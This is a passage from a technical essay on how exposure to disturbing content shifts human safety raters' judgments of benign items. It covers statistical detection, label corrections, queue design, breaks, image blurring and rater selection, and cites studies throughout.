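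A lasting shift of 3 points would still stay inside the team's limits on most days, and the chart would take about a week on average to detect it. A cumulative chart is faster. Each day the team adds to yesterday's total the amount by which the flag rate exceeds 50%, subtracts an allowance of 1.5 points, and resets the total to zero if it is negative. With an alarm at 4.2 points, this chart would detect the same shift in three or four days on average, with about as many false alarms as the first chart. A second total, which instead adds the amount by which the flag rate falls below 50%, would detect shifts toward leniency.

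These charts detect drift from any cause. To isolate carryover, the software should insert anchors at random points, and the team should compare each rater's answers after disturbing items with their answers after calm ones. Random placement prevents routing from making the anchors after disturbing items worse than the others. If a fifth of the team's 1,000 daily anchors followed disturbing items, the team could detect a shift from 50% to 55% in about five working days. Disturbing runs might still be more common at certain times of day, so this analysis also needs a term for position.

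Standard attention checks are not enough to catch changes in accuracy during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* analyzes data from 2,571 crowdworkers who each sorted 200 small photographs into categories such as cats and trucks. Accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first and second halves of the session for 18 of them, nine of whom had passed the attention checks. One annotator's accuracy fell to about 15% for a stretch in the middle and then recovered, which a comparison of the first and last items would miss. The pictures were easy and unemotional, so these drops are not evidence about the effects of disturbing material.

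Teams without anchors can look at the length of runs of identical labels. In the Setswana project by Abdulmumin and colleagues, the average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9 as agreement fell. In a moderation queue, though, runs also get longer when violations become rarer. If a rater flags a share p of items independently of one another, the average run is about 1/[2p(1 − p)] labels long. The average is 5.6 labels at a flag rate of 10% and 10.5 at 5%, so moving to a queue with fewer violations could nearly double the average run of a perfectly attentive rater.

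### Taking the shift out of the labels

Suppose a good experiment finds that disturbing items raise the log-odds of a flag by 0.2, and raters who have just seen such items flag 12% of benign ones. The correction subtracts the shift on the log-odds scale:

ln(0.12/0.88) − 0.2 = −1.99 − 0.2 = −2.19

Converting back gives 1/(1 + e^2.19), or about 10%. Among 10,000 benign items, the corrected number of flags falls from 1,200 to about 1,000.

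With 283 raters per group, the experiment would estimate the shift with a standard error of about 0.07, so the corrected rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 11.4%. A coefficient from a mixed-effects model also applies to a particular rater and item. When raters and items vary a lot, the overall flag rate moves by somewhat less than the coefficient implies.

The correction can adjust the share of raters who flag each item, but it doesn't identify the 200 wrong flags. The adjustment can change an item's label only when the vote is close. An item that 55% of raters flagged becomes an even split, while one that 90% flagged falls to 88% and keeps its label. A team can train its model directly on the corrected shares, but if it needs yes-or-no labels, it has to get another opinion on the items near 50%.

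The more direct remedy is to have a second rater, who has been doing calm work, relabel the items judged just after disturbing ones. This costs more, but it corrects individual items and requires no estimate of the shift. The second rater should also check a random sample of all the other labels, because the team can't estimate the overall error rate from suspicious labels alone. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) describes a method that does this for cells in microscope images. In a test with 1,374 cells, the method checked a random tenth of the labels against an expert's, about four in each round of work. The error rate stayed close to the 10% target even though the mix of cells changed. The test did not involve a rater whose standard was shifting.

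Another approach is to keep every label but give those made after disturbing items less weight in training. Suppose these labels make up 30% of the data and their flag rate is 2 percentage points too high, which raises the overall rate by 0.6 points. Halving their weight reduces the excess only to 0.35 points, and removing it entirely means discarding all of these labels. Because of routing, that would remove many of the sinister-sounding but benign questions that matter most for preventing over-refusal.

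Educational testing offers a different kind of correction, because examiners have long had to deal with harsh and lenient graders. The many-facet Rasch model, in the form that *Cognitive Diagnostic Models for Rater Effects* gives, is

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − β_k − η

P_k is the chance that a grader gives score k, θ is the student's ability, β_k is how hard it is to get score k instead of the one below, and η is the grader's severity. In safety labelling, θ would be how harmful a reply is. A harsh safety rater gives higher harm scores, so their η would be negative. Once the model has estimated η for each rater, it can estimate θ as if everyone had the same standard.

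The basic model gives each rater a single, constant severity, η. According to *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026), common versions are limited because they treat a rater's severity as independent of the order of the work. This assumption rules out carryover. *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* presents a version in which severity can change and each period's value depends on the previous one.

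Drift models can correct for a rater becoming harsher without information about the cause. This is a weakness when a whole team becomes harsher together, for example after an attack fills everyone's queue with violent videos, because the model may attribute the harsher ratings to worse items. Anchor items solve this by giving the model a reference whose severity hasn't changed.

A team could also stop sending items to a rater whose recent accuracy has dropped, rather than adjust the labels. The system in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* sends each item to a person or a classifier, depending partly on the person's recent record. It outperformed systems that ignored changes over time, but the tests used simulated experts. Keeping such a record also requires items with known answers.

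### When a correction makes labels worse

All these methods except drift models assume that the calm judgment is right, and drift models assume the same of the standard the anchors represent. Either assumption may be false. If a run of weapons requests has taught a rater to spot a disguised one, subtracting 0.2 from the log-odds would remove what the rater learned. Raters' standards can also shift in a calm queue, as they did in the prevalence experiments.

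Harmful test items with agreed answers help the team tell whether raters' sensitivity (d′) or their threshold for flagging (c) has changed. If d′ is higher after a disturbing block and raters flag no more benign items, the team should keep the labels from that block. If only c has changed, a correction is reasonable, provided the team can say why the earlier threshold was better.

Borderline items have no agreed answer, so no test can show which viewing context produces the correct label. A team could instead choose a target and state it openly, such as the average label from raters who saw the item after a random mix of other items. That choice isn't neutral either, but it at least avoids assuming that raters judge best after an hour of benign content such as recipes.

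An average correction can also be wrong for almost everyone. Suppose disturbing items raise the log-odds of a harsh label by 0.6 for half the raters, who carry over disgust, and lower them by 0.2 for the other half, who judge by contrast. The average shift is 0.2. Subtracting it from everyone's log-odds leaves the first half 0.4 too harsh and makes the second half 0.4 too lenient, up from 0.2. Estimating a separate shift for each rater would avoid this, but few raters label enough test items for a reliable estimate.

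Applying a correction only when the shift is statistically significant repeats the mistake in Grizzle's procedure. If the true shift is 0.1 and the standard error is 0.073, only estimates above about 0.143 count as a significant harsh shift. Most experiments would therefore lead to no correction, and any correction for a harsh shift would be at least 43% too large.

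## Queue designs and viewing tools that might reduce the shift

A team could try to prevent the shift, rather than correct labels afterwards, by changing the order of the items, how they look on screen, or who sees them. Much of the published advice for people who do this work aims instead to make it less distressing. *Locating Risk* (2025) treats annotators, moderators and red-teamers as facing similar psychological risks, so advice written for moderators plausibly applies to safety raters too. But reducing raters' distress doesn't necessarily steady their labels, and a tool can also change labels without making raters feel better.

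### Arranging the queue

The easiest option is to shuffle the items separately for each rater. If ordinary order effects explain most of the shift, this may be enough. Gailit and colleagues did this and suggest that the different sequences may partly explain why their annotators disagreed. Separate shuffling turns an error that all raters share into visible disagreement, so a team that judges quality by agreement alone might wrongly conclude that shuffling made the labels worse.

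Shuffling can also remove context. In *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering On Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations* (2019), one version of the task mixed utterances from different speakers and recordings so that workers couldn't adapt to any one speaker. Someone rating a red-teaming dialogue often needs the earlier turns to see what the user is trying to get. A team can keep that context by shuffling whole dialogues, but any carryover between turns in the same dialogue will remain.

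A bigger decision is whether to put disturbing and benign items in separate queues. If leftover disgust or anger is the main influence, separate queues protect the benign items in the calm queue, as long as annotators don't come to it straight from the disturbing queue. But disturbing items will also be more common in one queue than in the other, and that difference can change annotators' standards.

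The table shows what would happen in three queues if instant feedback led the rater from the earlier examples, who has a d′ of 2, to the criterion that produces the fewest mistakes.

| Queue | Harmful items in the queue | Criterion c | Harmful items flagged | Benign items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disturbing | 60% | −0.2 | 88% | 21% |
| Mixed | 10% | 1.1 | 46% | 2% |
| Calm | 1% | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

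Real raters would probably adjust less than this, but they would still be much more likely to flag the same question about wasps in the disturbing queue than in the calm one. Without feedback, contrast should make them less likely to flag it in the disturbing queue. Two teams could therefore set up the same pair of queues and get opposite errors, depending on whether they tell raters the right answers.

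Mixing benign and disturbing items at a fixed ratio gives every rater the same prevalence of disturbing content and keeps comparisons between similar items fair. But more benign items then follow disturbing ones, and more people have to see disturbing material.

Shuffling the queue at random doesn't keep the proportion of disturbing items steady over short stretches. If 10% of items are disturbing, about 7% of ten-item stretches will contain three or more of them, and about 12% of twenty-item stretches will contain none. Software could place exactly one disturbing item in every block of ten, but raters might then learn that the rest of the block is safe once they have seen it. Scattering five at random through each block of fifty would be a reasonable compromise.

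The next table compares the main options. "Learned prevalence" assumes that raters get feedback.

| Option | If contrast dominates | If leftover feeling dominates | If learned prevalence dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate queues | Raters in the calm queue become harsher | Benign items in the calm queue are safer | Raters in the calm queue become more lenient |
| Fixed-ratio mix | Slight, steady leniency | Slight, steady harshness | One standard for everyone |
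| Buffer items | Help if they resemble the ordinary queue | Help as time passes | Little effect |
| Breaks | Little effect | Help | Little effect |
| Reference examples | Help | Little effect, or harm if they are upsetting | Little effect |
| Instant feedback | May override the shift | Uncertain | Causes the shift |

### Buffer items, breaks and exposure limits

A team can follow a disturbing item with buffer items, whose labels it ignores, so that the carryover fades before the labels count. Suppose again that disturbing material raises the flag rate by 4 percentage points and that the effect halves every five items. Ten buffer items would reduce the effect to 1 point. But if ten disturbing items are scattered through a queue of 100, putting ten buffers after each would double the work. Grouping the disturbing items into a single run would require only ten buffers, though disgust or anger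 could build up more during the run.

A sample of the ordinary queue would be a safer buffer than soothing items such as recipes, which could replace a lenient shift with a harsh one. In the range-frequency model with a memory of four items, an item of severity 3 gets a J of 1, the highest possible score, when it follows four recipes of severity 0. After ordinary items of severity 0, 1, 2 and 4, its J is 0.75.

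A break lets time pass without showing the rater anything new. If the shift comes from a feeling, a ten-minute break should work about as well as ten minutes of buffer items. If it comes from contrast, the rater may still compare new items with the disturbing ones after the break. Testing a break against buffers of the same length would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither breaks nor buffers are likely to remove what raters have learned about prevalence, since that learning lasted through gaps of hours in Wolfe's experiment.

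Mihalache and Szostak (2025), in *Wellbeing-Centered UX*, recommend software that reminds moderators to take a break after long or severe exposure and lets them set the frequency and length of their breaks. Drawing on research about breaks in other kinds of work, they say that emotionally taxing tasks may call for breaks of 20 minutes or more, while repetitive or visually demanding work often benefits from short, frequent ones. Content moderation is both taxing and repetitive. The advice is meant to help moderators recover, and a break that restores their concentration may or may not restore their usual standard for judging benign items.

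Filling breaks with something pleasant has produced mixed results. *Awe Versus Aww* (Cook, Cai and Wohn, 2022) tested whether looking at pictures of baby animals or awe-inspiring landscapes during breaks would reduce stress in more than 300 experienced moderators as they judged 200 invented posts. The pictures did little good, and people who had moderated for longer had a worse experience. The researchers think that accumulated negative emotion cancelled most of the benefit. *No evidence of protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the result as an increase in stress and distress.

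*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which pleasant videos during breaks reduced negative emotions among people labelling footage of car accidents. Both studies aimed to change how people felt.

Another option is to limit how long anyone works with disturbing material each day. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators from several countries, who spent an average of 3.0 hours a day on potentially distressing content, and 19 in the United States, who spent 4.7. The number of hours did not reliably predict symptoms of post-traumatic stress or depression in either sample. But most people reported about four hours or less, possibly because their employers already had limits, so the study is weak evidence against limits and can't show the effect of eight hours a day.

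The international moderators also reported an average of 13 unwanted memories of their work in the previous two weeks. Disturbing material can therefore come back to mind while a rater labels harmless questions, even when the queues are strictly separate.

A daily limit on disturbing content could protect raters but make their labels less reliable, because they would have to change queues every day. If the first 50 labels after each change are unreliable, a rater who changes queues on each of 20 working days produces 1,000 unreliable labels a month, compared with 50 for a rater who changes once a month. *I've Seen Enough* recommends limits on daily and weekly exposure, and also suggests that moderators sometimes need to move to other work for weeks or months. The longer rotation seems better for the labels, as long as raters don't spend more time each day on disturbing content.

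Teams that keep a daily limit could schedule the disturbing work last. Raters would then label the day's benign items first, and both contrast effects and a passing mood would have the night to fade. But raters would see the worst material when they were most tired and go home straight afterwards, and an employer might reasonably decide that cleaner labels don't justify this.

### Reference examples and feedback

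If raters judge each item by comparison, a team can give them fixed points of comparison, such as a few labelled examples that stay on screen. The range-frequency model gives an idea of how much this might help. Without examples, it predicts a J of 0.275 for an item of severity 3 just after a disturbing queue and 0.75 in a calm one. If the screen always shows one example of severity 0 and one of severity 10, and the rater includes both in the comparison, the scores become 0.32 and 0.48, and the gap between the queues shrinks by about two thirds.

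The examples also lower the score in the calm queue to just below a threshold of 0.5. The choice of examples therefore sets the standard that raters apply. An extreme example makes everything else look mild, and if it is upsetting, it also keeps the rater upset all day. Examples just above and just below the policy line would avoid most of both effects and show the rater where the line is.

Examples may be most useful at the start of a session. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 workers scored five items, with two workers for each of the 120 possible orders. The average scores of good and bad items were closer together when those items came early. The researchers attribute this to people holding back at first in case something more extreme is coming. A safety rater who has already seen examples of how bad the material gets has less reason to hold back.

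There is another reason to ask which rule an item breaks instead of how harmful it is. Kern and colleagues cite survey research showing that questions about opinions are more sensitive to wording and order than questions about facts, and the rule question is closer to a factual one. Mihalache and Szostak suggest software that highlights the relevant part of a long policy, which would make the rule question easier to answer.

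Another suggestion is to show moderators a user's recent violations. This is useful evidence if the policy takes a user's record into account. Otherwise, showing a death threat from last week beside a harmless post from today is likely to produce carryover.

Feedback is harder to recommend or reject because it can suppress contrast but also teach raters to expect a certain share of harmful items, which they then expect in the next queue. A team with separate queues could give feedback only on items with known answers and keep the harmful share of those items the same in both queues. The blood-cell experiment by Epping and colleagues suggests that raters would then apply similar standards in each queue, although its participants didn't switch queues.

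### Blurring images and softening text

Meta lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale. *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation* (Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues, 2026) tested both in a simulated moderation task. In the first study, 309 online workers judged 32 images, most of them disturbing, against rules modelled on Facebook's. The researchers randomly assigned people to see the images blurred, in greyscale or unchanged. Mood and anxiety worsened by similar amounts in all three groups, and the groups had similar numbers of intrusive memories while reading an unrelated article afterwards.

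The second study let 365 people choose whether to see images unchanged, blurred or in greyscale. About 70% chose unchanged images, often because they wanted to judge accurately. Those who chose blur or greyscale thought it had softened the impact, but their mood and anxiety changed about as much as everyone else's. They also found their intrusive memories more distressing than the others did, probably because people who are more sensitive to such images were more likely to choose a modified version.

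The researchers also checked accuracy on 14 clear violations. Every group averaged between 13.4 and 13.7 correct answers, so the tools don't seem to make people miss obvious harm. But the check left out the 10 images on which people had disagreed in pilot tests, where a change in standard should show first. The first study also excluded 40 people for wrong answers on eight neutral or ambiguous images that broke no rules. Some were presumably careless, but others may have been judging harmless images too harshly after a run of gruesome ones, so the exclusions may have removed evidence of carryover.

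Lewitzka and colleagues describe an earlier test with working moderators, who spent two weeks viewing unchanged images and then two weeks viewing either greyscale images (76 people) or blurred images (37 people). Positive feelings increased with greyscale and decreased with blur, while negative feelings did not change. Everyone saw the unchanged images first, so anything else that changed between the two periods could have affected the results.

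In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) gave online workers more control. Each worker used one of six screens to sort nine images: three sexual, three graphic and three safe. Accuracy here means the share of images they put in the right category.

| Screen | Accuracy compared with no blur, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed medium blur | −11.5 |
| Fixed strong blur | −26.9 |
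| Strong blur with a slider to adjust it | −4.5 (not significant) |
| Strong blur, click to reveal a small area | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Strong blur, hover to reveal a small area | +0.4 (not significant) |

Of those who used the hover screen, 18% said the work would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw unblurred images. The slider increased positive feelings, but none of the interactive screens changed negative feelings. The shift was also very short, at nine images.

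Fixed blur reduced accuracy much less in the later experiments by Lewitzka and colleagues, who had adjusted or replaced any image that pilot participants couldn't recognise. They also counted only answers to obvious violations. Neither measure of accuracy shows whether blur would make raters harsher or more lenient on harmless images. People who saw blurred images reported putting a lot of effort into imagining the missing details, and Lewitzka and colleagues point out that someone might mistake a blurred picture of a sleeping person for a dead body. If that happened often, blur would make raters flag more benign images.

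HateBuffer applies the same idea to text. It hides the target of a hateful comment, replaces offensive phrases with milder ones, and reveals the original words on request. Park and colleagues divided 80 people into four groups of 20, and each person rated and moderated 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. In the table below, the share of ordinary comments deleted was calculated from the published averages for accuracy and for hateful comments deleted.

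| What people saw | Severity rating of hateful comments, 1 to 5 | Hateful comments deleted | Ordinary comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 62% | 4% | 18 |
| Hidden targets | 3.56 | 54% | 4% | 18 |
| Softened phrases | 3.66 | 67% | 7% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 71% | 13% | 25 |

People in every group felt worse and more tired afterwards, and the tool had no detectable effect on mood or tiredness. It lowered the severity ratings in all three groups that used it, but this isn't carryover, because the tool had changed the comments themselves. If a team stored those ratings with the original comments, a model trained on them would learn that the original wording was milder than people find it.

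People with the full tool gave lower severity ratings but deleted more comments of both kinds. Their averages imply a criterion of about 0.3, compared with about 0.7 for people who saw the original text. The differences in accuracy and in hateful comments deleted were not significant, so the apparent shift toward harsher judgments may be due to chance.

If the increase in deleted ordinary comments is real, contrast could explain it, because ordinary comments should look worse when the hateful ones around them look milder. But people who saw hidden targets also gave lower severity ratings, and they deleted no more ordinary comments than the control group did. The design of the screen is another possible cause. Park and colleagues also marked and paraphrased words in the ordinary comments so that the markings wouldn't show which comments were hateful, and a harmless phrase may look suspicious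 when there is an option to reveal the original wording.

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this with 202 online workers, about half of whom received the instruction and three reminders. Those who imagined the glass had an average of 9.4 intrusive memories in five minutes, and the others had 9.9. Imagining the glass made no difference to anxiety or mood either.

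The experiment was about distress, but its data might also contain evidence of carryover. Each of the 102 people in the control group judged 32 images in a random order, including eight on which people tend to disagree and four ambiguous ones that broke no rules. The data are public, and if they include the image order, an analyst could check whether people flagged those 12 images more often just after an obvious violation.

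### Choosing raters by mood and tiredness

A team could also leave the items alone and choose who sees them. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, describes a system that ranks the available annotators for each item. The score for an annotator is

score = Σ pᵢ × [w × a + (1 − w) × aᵢ]

The sum covers the labels that the model being trained considers most likely. For each label, pᵢ is the model's probability for it and aᵢ is the annotator's expected current accuracy on items with that label. The annotator's expected overall accuracy is a. The weight w is between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on how uncertain the model is.

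Mood and tiredness both change an annotator's expected accuracy. On a scale from 1 to 10, each point above the annotator's usual mood raises accuracy by 6%. Tiredness begins after 50 recent labels and rises one level with every 20 more. Each level lowers accuracy by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another, so someone who has just labelled 90 items is at the third level and loses 6% or 12%.

Accounting for mood and tiredness led to fewer wrong labels than using past accuracy alone. But Mortágua simulated the annotators and gave them the same responses to mood and tiredness that the system assumed, so an improvement was likely. The 6% figure is a cautious adaptation of research on happiness and productivity in other jobs. The simulated items included handwritten digits, wines and tumours, none of which would have upset a real annotator.

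To limit contrast effects, a safety labelling system would need to track what each rater had just seen, because even someone in an excellent mood could find a threat mild after viewing ten worse ones. The system would then send borderline items to raters who had just seen an ordinary mix. The team would also need to assign some items at random so that it could still measure carryover.

Recording raters' moods raises a privacy problem. *I've Seen Enough* suggests asking moderators to rate their distress while they work, but keeping the answers from the employer and making them hard to link to individuals. Software that assigns items by mood needs to link answers to individuals. If Schwarz and Clore are right, asking raters about the previous batch might reduce the shift toward harsher ratings in the next one, even if nobody stored the answer, because the question would remind them where their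 mood came from.
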